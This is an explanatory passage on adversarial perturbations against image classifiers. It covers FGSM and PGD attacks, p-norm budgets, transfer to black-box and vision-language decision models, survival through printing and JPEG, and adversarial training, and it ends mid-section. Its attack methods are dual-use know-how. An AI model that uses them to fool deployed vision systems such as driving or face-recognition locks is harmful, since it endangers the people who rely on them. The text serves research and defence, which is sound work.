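# Imperceptible adversarial perturbations: how image classifiers are fooled by changes people do not notice

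## Classifiers, perturbations and how adversarial images are found

An adversarial image is an image that an attacker has made or altered so that a computer model labels it wrongly. In the best-known cases, the attacker very slightly changes the pixels of an ordinary photograph that the model labels correctly. The model then gives it a different label, although a person comparing the two pictures side by side sees no difference. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two pictures. Researchers have studied such perturbations in neural networks since 2013, some because an attacker might exploit them, others because it is odd that they fool models that otherwise recognise objects very well. The general term is "adversarial example", which also covers sound recordings, e-mails and computer files.

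### Images, scores and gradients

A computer stores a grey photograph as a grid of whole numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour photograph has three such grids, for red, green and blue, so even a small one of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 numbers. Many papers divide these numbers by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, where one step of the original scale is about 0.004.

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test classifiers, the list has 1,000 labels. Usually the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. The scores depend on the image, x, and on the model's parameters, θ, which are the numbers (often many millions) that training adjusts.

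Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label, y. For a picture of a panda, a "panda" score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast the loss would rise if one number increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. To train a model, engineers compute the slopes for the parameters and shift each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this over many images.

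An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and computes a slope for every pixel value of a single image. If the slope at some pixel is 0.02, brightening that pixel by one step adds about 0.02 to the loss; if the slope is negative, darkening the pixel raises the loss. This takes little compute, because the routine that calculates slopes for the parameters during training also calculates them for the pixels. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post for general readers, describes the result as a little push. The attacker finds the direction in which a picture of an airplane scores higher for "cat" and moves the picture that way.

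### The standard problem

How far may the attacker push? Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the task in what is now its standard form. Given an image x with correct label y, find the perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the budget, the largest size the attacker allows. The attacker looks for the change no bigger than ε that raises the loss the most. The altered pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255, or the result is no longer an image. The attacker uses high loss as a proxy for the real goal, a wrong label, and succeeds once the score of some other label is higher than that of the correct one.

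Mądry and colleagues placed the attacker's maximisation inside a minimisation by the defender, who chooses θ to keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change. Training a model on adversarial images in this way is called adversarial training.

No formula gives the best δ for a deep network, so attackers search for it. They move every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, recompute the slopes at the new point, and step again. If a value moves further from the original than the budget allows, they bring it back to the limit. This method is called projected gradient descent. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes just one such step. The loss can have many separate peaks, so a search of this kind may end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked this on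 small images of handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and of objects (CIFAR-10). For each of five images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points within the budget. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height. This is decent evidence that the search comes close to the highest loss that slopes alone can find, though, as they acknowledged, it cannot rule out an isolated higher peak.

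There is an older way to pose the problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fixed the wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to: the classifier labels x + δ as t, and x + δ is a valid image

where t is the label the attacker wants. The two versions yield different kinds of result. Minimising the size gives a distance for each image, namely how far it lies from the nearest picture with label t. Fixing the budget gives an error rate, the share of images that an attacker can get mislabelled at a given ε. An error rate without its ε therefore means very little.

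### Measuring a perturbation: the p-norms

Both versions need a single number for the size of a perturbation, which is itself a list of thousands of numbers. The usual choice is a p-norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Attack papers use three p-norms. The 2-norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The ∞-norm is the size of the largest single change, because the largest entry dominates the formula as p grows without limit. The 0-norm is the number of values that changed. Mathematicians do not regard it as a true norm, but researchers in the field call it one.

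Take a toy image of four grey pixels with the values 100, 150, 200 and 50, and change them to 103, 150, 196 and 50. The perturbation is (3, 0, −4, 0). Two values changed, so the 0-norm is 2. The 2-norm is the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. The largest change is 4, so the ∞-norm is 4. Here is the same perturbation beside two others:

| Perturbation | 0-norm | 2-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
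| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (2, −2, 2, −2) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 40, 0) | 1 | 40 | 40 |

The perturbation that changes every pixel is the largest of the three by the 0-norm and the smallest by the other two. An attacker with an ∞-norm limit of 4 could use either of the top two rows, while one who may alter only one pixel could use only the bottom row. The choice of norm therefore determines whether the attacker makes a faint change everywhere or a strong one in a few places. The 2-norm also grows with the size of the picture, which is why Szegedy and colleagues reported a root-mean-square change per pixel instead. For example, changing all 120,000 values of the colour photograph above by 2 steps gives an ∞-norm of 2 but a 2-norm of about 693.

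The ∞-norm has become the most common choice. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for it on the grounds that an ordinary image file discards anything finer than one step in 255, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than that. In one extreme case in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) got Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet network, to mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a single step. They declined to say which norm is best and warned that none perfectly measures similarity as people see it.

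### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one specific wrong label, and so lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gives the example of an intruder trying to get past a face-recognition lock. The system has to mistake the intruder for someone with access, not just for any other person. Targeted attacks are harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one but not the reverse. Some targets are also harder than others, so Carlini and Wagner reported results for the easiest wrong label, the hardest, and one drawn at random.

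The attacks described so far are white-box attacks, which assume that the attacker has access to the model's parameters and can therefore compute the gradient. NIST (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study such a strong attacker. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals but may be able to submit images and see the resulting labels. Many attackers fall between the two, such as one who knows the network's design but not its parameters. Goodfellow complained that authors use "black box" for very different amounts of access, so it helps to check whether the attacker in a given experiment could query the model, how often, and whether the replies included scores or only labels.

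A black-box attacker can still use gradients by computing a perturbation on their own model and relying on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues found this in their first experiments. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two small networks with different designs on one half, and trained a third, with the same design as the first, on the other half. They then altered the test images until the first network misclassified all of them, and tested the other two on the altered images. The second network misclassified 26.2 percent and the third 5.9 percent. Random noise of about the same strength produced error rates of 2 to 3 percent, roughly the same as on clean images.

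An error rate of 5.9 percent makes this a weak attack. But when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same perturbations by more than half, the two error rates rose to 98 and 43 percent, while noise of the same strength still had almost no effect. Attackers can also improve transfer by computing one perturbation against several models at once. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 result by Liu and colleagues, who made images against four ImageNet networks together and tested them on a fifth. The fifth network's accuracy fell to between 0 and 6 percent, depending on which network they held out. Their perturbations averaged about 17 steps out of 255, ten times the size of those in the white-box ImageNet experiments of 2013. In both experiments, high rates of transfer came with larger changes to the image, which are easier to see.

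### "Imperceptible" perturbations and the dispute over the term

Attacks on learned classifiers predate the term "adversarial examples". Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace them to work from 2004 on rewording e-mails to get past spam filters, and Battista Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based attacks in 2013. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues, later that year, drew attention because its attacks changed the images so little. They had expected a good classifier to tolerate small alterations, since these do not turn one object into another. But for every network and every image they tried, they found a very similar picture that the network got wrong. Their best-known figure shows photographs of assorted things that AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled correctly, next to near-copies that it labelled as ostriches. The average distortion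 was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps in 255. Size alone did not explain the errors. A network still had 51 percent accuracy on MNIST digits that random noise had made hardly readable, but it got every digit wrong when the perturbations were computed for that network, though these were only about a sixteenth as strong.

They called these perturbations "imperceptible" and the altered images "adversarial examples". They did not test whether viewers could see the perturbations, so "imperceptible" describes only how the images looked to the researchers themselves.

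Goodfellow says he coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper. Four years later, he and his co-authors on the OpenAI post defined it more widely, as any input that an attacker "has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The input need not be a slightly altered copy of another. Goodfellow's example is his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". The photograph qualifies because he had looked for a setting that would confuse the model. The attempt does not have to succeed either; otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 percent by definition.

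The wider definition also stops using human judgment as the standard of correctness. A mistake is a departure from the correct answer, and people make mistakes too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, insisted on this because they wanted to know whether such images could mislead people. If adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, or if people had to label them correctly, none could exist for people and the experiment would have made no sense.

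Whether the definition limits the size of the change affects where the correct label comes from. If the perturbation is small enough, the altered picture keeps the original's label, and a computer can score millions of attacks without human judges. Without a limit, someone has to look at each picture. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) designed a contest with no such limit, in which attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. An attack counted only if every human judge agreed on which of the two it was and the model confidently gave the other answer. Because people had to check the entries, the rules capped each team at ten attacks a day.

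The choice of definition also affects how to set ε, the limit on the size of the perturbation. Researchers who follow the 2013 usage will set ε low enough that viewers notice no change. Goodfellow calls this a misconception. In his view, ε marks the region where the original label can safely be assumed to apply, so it should be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows. The two rules can give very different values. In their 2014 experiments on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε at 0.25, or about 64 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. The change is obvious, but people can still read the digits easily.

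The choice of definition also affects what a defence has to withstand. Brown and colleagues point out that a model which resists small changes to all of an image's pixels may still fail when someone rotates the image slightly. Under the narrow definition, that model still counts as robust. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted the wide definition for a similar reason. They argued that what matters for security is that an adversary supplied the input, whatever it looks like. Their argument is the stronger one where security is concerned, because requiring invisibility means assuming that attackers need it, and that assumption needs evidence. The narrow definition does make scoring easy and unambiguous, which probably explains much of its continued use.

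*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by slightly perturbing a real one. NIST describes adversarial examples as similar to the original and "often" imperceptible to people.

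## The three aims: misclassification, imperceptibility and effectiveness

An attacker who alters an image usually wants the model to mislabel it (misclassification), people not to notice the change (imperceptibility), and the attack to keep working after the image leaves the attacker's computer (effectiveness). For example, the attack should still work if someone compresses the file, photographs a print of it or feeds it to a different model.

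Papers list the aims differently. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (Luo, Liu et al., 2018) assumes misclassification and names two further factors, imperceptibility and robustness, where robustness means that an altered image keeps its wrong label after changes such as compression or blurring. Most papers use "robustness" for a model's resistance to attack, so "effectiveness" is less confusing. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht et al., 2019), a taxonomy written with self-driving cars in mind, includes imperceptibility among the attacker's goals and adds scope. A perturbation may have to work on only one image, on one kind of scene, such as snowy roads, or on nearly every image.

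### Misclassification

"A wrong label" can mean several things, some harder to achieve than others. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, distinguished four goals:

| Goal | What the attacker has to achieve | Example with handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | A lower score for the correct label, even if that label still wins | The score for "7" drops from 0.99 to 0.55 |
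| Misclassification | Any label other than the correct one | The model reads the 7 as some other digit |
| Targeted misclassification | An input of any kind that gets a chosen label | The model reads a pattern of speckles as a 3 |
| Source/target misclassification | A chosen label for a particular existing image | The model reads the 7, with a few speckles added, as a 3 |

Papernot and colleagues used "source/target misclassification" for what Carlini and Wagner and most later authors call a targeted attack. They reserved "targeted misclassification" for cases with no original image, such as pictures by Nguyen and colleagues that look like noise to people but that a network confidently labels as, say, a television. Without an original for comparison, a viewer cannot detect a change, so imperceptibility in the usual sense does not apply.

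The usual score is the attack success rate, which Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, define as

success rate = (images labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) / (images labelled correctly before the attack)

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and an attack leaves 20 of those 80 correct and the other 20 photographs still wrong. The attack's success rate is 60/80, or 75 percent. The model's error rate under attack is 80 percent, because it includes the 20 mistakes the model made before the attack. Papers report both figures, which are easily confused. When the unaltered originals are missing, Zimmerli and colleagues estimate the success rate from the difference in accuracy between a similar clean collection and the attacked one. Across 684 pairings of model and attack, they found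 that this estimate was about 3 percentage points too low on average, since some alterations turn a wrong answer into a right one.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen label. Papernot and colleagues reached a 97 percent success rate on handwritten digits, for any starting digit and any target, while changing about 4 percent of the pixels. Calculating a success rate for confidence reduction requires first choosing how large a drop in confidence counts as success.

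A success rate also gives all mistakes equal weight. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, noted that an untargeted attack on ImageNet can turn one breed of sled dog into another. They therefore designed an attack that aims for the label with the lowest score on the original image, which tends to produce larger mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an airplane. They also counted how often the correct label dropped out of the model's five highest-scoring labels, which is harder to achieve than removing it from first place.

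### Imperceptible to whom?

Whether a change escapes notice depends on the observer. In Assion and colleagues' scheme, the observer may be a person looking at the image, a person looking at the model's output, or software.

Some researchers divide the changes a person is unlikely to notice into those that are small by a p-norm and those that are unremarkable for some other reason, such as a slight rotation of the whole picture. They call the second kind "attention-based", which is slightly misleading because their examples include SSIM, a formula that compares the structure of two images, and such formulas do not measure what a viewer attends to. A more useful distinction is between an altered image that is indistinguishable from the original, even side by side, and one that is inconspicuous, where a viewer could see the change on inspection but has no reason to look for it.

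The person looking at the output may never see the image. Some driving systems label every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, car or pedestrian. An attack that filled the output with nonsense would alert anyone monitoring it. An attacker could instead remove only the pedestrians from the output and leave the rest unchanged, so that it still looked like an ordinary street.

Software detectors, which may examine the input, the output or the activity inside the model, can catch perturbations that people miss. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), an announcement of research by Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda, explains why a small p-norm does little to hide a perturbation from them. The added noise often has a different mix of fine and coarse patterns from the photograph, and a filter can look for this difference even when the noise is too faint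 for a viewer to notice easily.

Imperceptibility should be scored separately for each kind of observer. For people, the score could be the share of viewers who can pick out the altered image. For detection software, it is the share of altered images flagged, together with the share of ordinary images flagged by mistake. Attack papers have mostly relied on a p-norm instead. Luo and colleagues used a distance that gives less weight to changes in busy parts of an image. By that measure, their altered images of small objects were much closer to the originals than those from Papernot's method (52 versus 92). But their attack uses the same measure to choose which pixels to change, so it was bound to score well. Their other evidence was eight sets of pictures for readers to compare.

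### How the aims compete

Carlini and Wagner describe how Szegedy and colleagues turned their problem, the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, into one that a computer can solve:

minimise c · ‖x′ − x‖₂² + loss(x′, t), with every pixel value of x′ between 0 and 1

Here x′ is the altered image, and the loss is low when the model gives t a high score. The constant c sets how heavily the size of the change is penalised. A large c keeps the altered image close to the original but may leave the label unchanged, while a small c lets the attacker get the label with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks minimise a similar sum, but the constant multiplies the misclassification term instead.

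A toy example shows the effect of c. Let s be the size of the change, and suppose that the loss is 6 − s until it reaches zero at s = 6, and that t becomes the top label once s reaches 5. The attacker minimises c·s² + 6 − s, which is lowest at s = 1/(2c). With c = 0.25, the change has size 2 and the label stays correct. With c = 0.1, it has size 5, just enough to make t the top label. With c = 0.09, it has size about 5.6, so t is the top label by a small margin. In practice, the attacker repeats the minimisation with different values of c, narrowing the range each time, to find the smallest change that works.

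The formula contains no term for effectiveness. The smallest change that works leaves the image just across the boundary between two labels, where a slight disturbance can push it back. Luo and colleagues therefore maximised the gap between the score of the target label and the highest score of any other label, subject to a limit on visibility. In their example, two altered versions of one picture were both labelled "ship" with a score of 0.6. After JPEG compression, the version with the larger gap was still labelled "ship", with a score of 0.5, but the other was labelled "dog". Carlini and Wagner likewise used high-confidence adversarial images to transfer an attack from an ordinary network to a defended one. A larger gap generally requires a larger perturbation, so effectiveness also competes with imperceptibility.

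### Printing and compression

Kurakin and colleagues tested how well small perturbations work on printed images. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool the network Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and used software to crop each picture from the photos. They took the photos by hand in normal indoor light without precisely controlling distance or angle, and they did nothing to make the perturbations more robust to printing and photographing.

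Their measure, the destruction rate, starts from images that the model labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. It is the share of these that the model labels correctly again once they have gone through the printer and camera. They compared three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, which makes a single step; a basic iterative version, which makes many small ones; and the iterative attack that aims for the lowest-scoring label. The rates below, in percent, come from up to 102 randomly chosen photographs per entry, with budgets in steps out of 255:

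| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (one step) | 61.1 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 12.5 |
| Basic iterative | 71.7 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 40.4 |
| Lowest-scoring label | 82.1 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 72.2 |

Larger perturbations mostly survived printing and photographing better. On the photographs, the one-step fast method was more effective than the iterative methods at every perturbation size, while on the digital files it was less effective. At ε = 16, the iterative attack aimed at the lowest-scoring label cut the model's accuracy to 1 percent on the digital files but only to 60 percent on the photographs, losing most of its effect. The fast method left accuracy at 36 percent on both. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks depend on finely matched pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb.

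One of their results suggests that a confident wrong answer is not always a durable one. They repeated the experiment with only those images that the model had mislabelled with a score of at least 0.8. For the fast method at ε = 16, the destruction rate fell from 12.5 to 5.1 percent, as expected, but for the basic iterative method it rose from 40 to 60 percent. A high score on the digital file may depend on delicate matching that a camera destroys, so an attacker has to test durability rather than judge it from the score alone.

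Luo and colleagues count an altered image as surviving a disturbance only if it keeps the target label. Kurakin and colleagues use a looser measure, in which the image survives unless the correct label returns. If compression changes the label of an altered cat image from the target "ship" to "dog", the image fails by the stricter measure but survives by the looser one. Survival rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

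Kurakin and colleagues found that changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5 percent of the fast and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, in some cases 80 to 90 percent of the iterative ones. JPEG matters most in practice because so many pictures are compressed with it. The format saves space by rounding off detail, including faint perturbations. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that recompression often restored the right label when a fast-gradient perturbation was small, but not when it was larger. *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* describes compression as part of almost every web application and a severe limit on where attacks can work. Its method accounts for compression while searching for a perturbation, and it succeeded more often than earlier compression-resistant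 attacks for the same amount of change.

In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, 76 percent of the images made with their own method kept the target label after JPEG compression, compared with 52 percent for an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. Papernot's method, which changes a few pixels by a lot, made the most visible perturbations of the four methods and ranked second for survival. This is consistent with the idea that large changes to a few pixels survive better than faint changes across the whole image.

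A more recent attack suggests that perturbations can be made harder to remove without becoming more visible. Yoshida and Okuda published the method, called IFAP, in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. It computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, splits it into coarse and fine patterns with the discrete cosine transform (which JPEG also uses), and adjusts the strength of each so that the perturbation's frequency profile follows the photograph's. A picture of gravel would get mostly fine noise, while a picture of sky would get little of it. According to Doshisha University's announcement, the results looked more natural than those of existing methods, fooled a wide range of networks, and survived JPEG compression and blurring better, because a filter could hardly remove the noise without damaging the picture too. This explanation is plausible, but the announcement gives no survival rates,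 so the size of the gain is unclear. Yoshida and Okuda also devised one of the measures of naturalness themselves, and it compares the same frequency profiles that IFAP is designed to match.

### Transfer to other models

Most attackers outside a laboratory do not have the target model's parameters, so they depend on transfer. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer in October 2026 on decision models, which take an instruction with a text or picture and return a choice, such as which button on a screen to press. Unlike an ImageNet classifier, these models have no fixed list of labels, but an attacker perturbs the picture in the same way. For each of 160 pairs of image and question, Lan and colleagues computed one perturbation against three models at once, with a budget of 8 steps out of 255. They randomly resized and padded the picture during the search, a common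 way to improve transfer.

The perturbations succeeded on 72 to 83 percent of the questions that the three source models had answered correctly. On four other models, the rates were 40, 20, 11 and 7 percent. The rates also varied with the subject of the picture. None of the four models was fooled on geometry diagrams, while two of them failed on about 40 percent of the web-page screenshots, although each of these groups had only 15 pictures. In the 2016 ImageNet experiment by Liu and colleagues, almost all the perturbations transferred, but they were more than twice as large. The models in the two experiments also differ greatly, so perturbation size may explain only part of the difference in transfer.

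Ordinary damage to the picture sometimes worked better than a computed attack. Lan and colleagues also applied noise, blur, brightness shifts, JPEG compression and reduced resolution, each at five strengths. The model that was fooled by only 7 percent of the transferred perturbations failed on at least one damaged version for 70 percent of the questions. The comparison favors ordinary damage, which got up to 25 tries per question while the computed perturbation got one, and which is often easy to see. It still shows how much a success rate depends on the number of attempts, and how much effectiveness an attacker loses by keeping the change small.

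### Models trained to resist

Defenders can also change the model. Zimmerli and colleagues describe adversarial training as the predominant defence. It takes a lot of computation because the defender has to generate new attacks at every training step. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the usual recipe, with ten attack steps per image, takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

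RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models defended in this way. By default it tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with no settings to adjust, which makes it harder for a defence's designers to make it look stronger than it is by using a weak test. The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and an ∞-norm budget of 8 steps. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record for accuracy under attack in this ranking from 71 to 73.7 percent, with a network trained on 500 million pictures, most of them computer-generated. The network labelled 93.7 percent of the unaltered test images correctly, so the attacks succeeded on about 21 percent of the images it would otherwise have labelled correctly. Against an undefended network, attacks within this budget succeed nearly every time.

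More computing power alone was unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves levelled off at about 90 percent accuracy under attack. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would keep 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 running for about 3,000 years.

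Resistance also depends on what the defender trained for. Zimmerli and colleagues further trained a standard ImageNet network on pictures overlaid with semi-transparent geometric shapes. The network became resistant to new arrangements of shapes but not to new colours. Six people labelled pictures with such overlays, with no time limit, and were right more than 93 percent of the time even at the heaviest setting. A RobustBench score likewise measures resistance to one kind of attack at one budget, so resistance to recolouring, rotation or overlays has to be tested separately.

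### When people change their label too

All these success rates rest on the assumption that the altered image still shows what the original showed. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that their best model got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, labelled each altered image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the originals. On average, they were right on about 64 percent of the altered images, and each did at least 21 percent worse on these than on the originals.

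An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39 percent of them, the model and most of the judges agreed on the same wrong label, as with a horse that had come to look like a dog. The other 61 percent no longer showed anything clearly.

RobustBench counts it as a mistake when a classifier labels that horse a dog, because the benchmark keeps the original label. Papernot and colleagues would not have counted the picture as a successful attack, since they require that people still classify it correctly. Whether the model is wrong depends on what the label describes. If it describes the animal that stood in front of the camera, the model and the people who see a dog are both wrong. If it describes what the picture now shows, the model is right, and the attacker has in effect drawn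 a different picture. A driving system has to identify what is really there, so for its owner the error is real even if people would make it too. Researchers who use the benchmark to find where machines fail and people do not should take the label from what people now see, and so should not count the dog as an error. For the unclear pictures no label is correct, and a model can be faulted only for answering with confidence.

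The horse example also shows that a change can be inconspicuous without being label-preserving, although researchers often treat the two properties as one. A viewer who sees only the altered picture has no reason to suspect tampering, but labels it a dog instead of a horse.

Such cases should be more common with defended models. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that images computed against adversarially trained networks mislead people more easily than those computed against ordinary ones. An ordinary network can be fooled by faint patterns that mean nothing to a viewer. If a network ignores such patterns, the attacker mostly has to add something that looks like part of another object. If so, the better a defence works, the less useful a benchmark with fixed labels is for assessing the errors that remain.

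Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test, which raises their model's accuracy under attack from 73.7 to 79.5 percent. This correction is a rough estimate, because the only judges were GPT-4 and three members of the team that built the model. It also probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat. The team inspected only the images the model got wrong, so any invalid images it labeled "correctly" stayed in. Some of the 727 removed images were also probably hard before anyone altered them, since the three people made mistakes on the originals too. There is much less doubt that invalid images exist, because in many of them the change is obvious next to the original.

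Lan and colleagues built a similar check into their benchmark. They counted an altered picture as a success only if two outside language models, acting as judges, could still work out the correct answer from it. On the three source models, the check lowered success rates from 72–83 percent to 56–65 percent. These lower figures may be too low, because a judge can fail when the perturbation has fooled it too, and not only when the perturbation has destroyed the evidence in the picture. Human viewers are needed to tell the two cases apart.

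## Why many tiny changes move a classifier and escape a viewer

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial images in 2013 and speculated that the cause was extreme non-linearity in deep networks. This would leave small pockets of misclassified images close to almost every picture. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has very many inputs, an attacker can change its output a lot by changing each input a little.

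### The linear argument

A linear classifier that chooses between two labels multiplies every pixel value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It gives one label if the score s is positive and the other if s is negative. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may change each pixel value by at most ε. Raising x₁ by ε adds εw₁ to the score, whatever happens at the other pixels. So the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, each by the full ε. The score rises by

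ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average absolute weight. However many pixels there are, the largest single change is still ε, but the rise in the score is proportional to n.

Karpathy's blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015) gives an example with ten inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1. The initial score is −3, which the classifier converts to a 5 percent probability for the label the attacker wants. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 5 to the score, which raises it to 2 and the probability to 88 percent. Half a unit is not a tiny change for inputs that range from −4 to 5, but a photograph has far more than ten inputs, so much smaller changes can add up to the same shift in score.

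A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. Put them on a scale from 0 to 1, let every weight be 0.01 or −0.01, and change each value by one grey level, or 1/255. If every change matches the sign of its weight, the score shifts by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

That is enough to take a probability from 5 to 95 percent.

Now choose the sign of each change by tossing a coin. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. What remains has a standard deviation of

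√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

and only about one random pattern in a thousand shifts the score by more than 0.05. The aligned pattern is 388 times as effective as typical random noise, 388 being the square root of the number of inputs. To match it, the noise would have to change each pixel by 388 grey levels, when there are only 255 steps between black and white. Yet the two one-level patterns have exactly the same size by every p-norm, since each changes every value by 1/255.

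### The fast gradient sign method and its repeated form

A deep network has no single list of weights, but it does have a slope for each pixel. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where g₁ to gₙ are the slopes at the original image. This has the same form as the linear score, with slopes in place of weights, so the best change within an ∞-norm budget of ε is again to move every value by ε in the direction of its slope's sign:

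x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method. Under a 2-norm budget, the same reasoning gives a change proportional to the slopes, so the pixels with the steepest slopes change most.

The method is exact for a linear classifier with two labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. They used the same ε against a maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces. It mislabelled 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that deep networks are close to linear.

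Projected gradient descent is the same step repeated with a smaller step size, α:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

Here gₜ holds the slopes of the loss at the current image xₜ, and "clip" keeps the perturbation within the allowed limit. If the loss were exactly linear, the slopes would never change, and the repeated method would end at the same image as the single step. Any extra damage the repeated method does therefore comes from curvature in the loss.

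Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it labelled 87.3 percent of clean images correctly. Attacks limited to changes of 8 grey levels cut its accuracy to 56.1 percent with a single step, 50 percent with seven smaller steps and 45.8 percent with twenty. The single step caused three quarters of the accuracy loss that twenty steps did, so the linear approximation was useful but clearly incomplete for this network. The proportion may well differ in ordinary networks.

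### The panda, and what rounding does to it

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated the method with a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google. According to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3 percent. The budget was 0.007 on the network's input scale, which Goodfellow and colleagues equated with the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

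Saving a picture in 8 bits rounds each pixel value to a whole number, so a pixel that an attack has moved from 120 to 120.4 returns to 120. Elsayed and colleagues note that the panda perturbation is too small for an ordinary 8-bit PNG file to store. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a blog post on common misconceptions, Goodfellow confirms that the attack changed the 32-bit numbers fed to the network but not the published 8-bit picture, so the two printed pandas are identical.

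The panda is good evidence of how sensitive GoogLeNet was, but it is not yet an attack that could be sent as an ordinary image file. The changes in such a file must survive rounding, which in practice means they must be whole grey levels. Carlini and Wagner's one-level attack on Inception v3 met this requirement.

### Why the viewer misses the pattern

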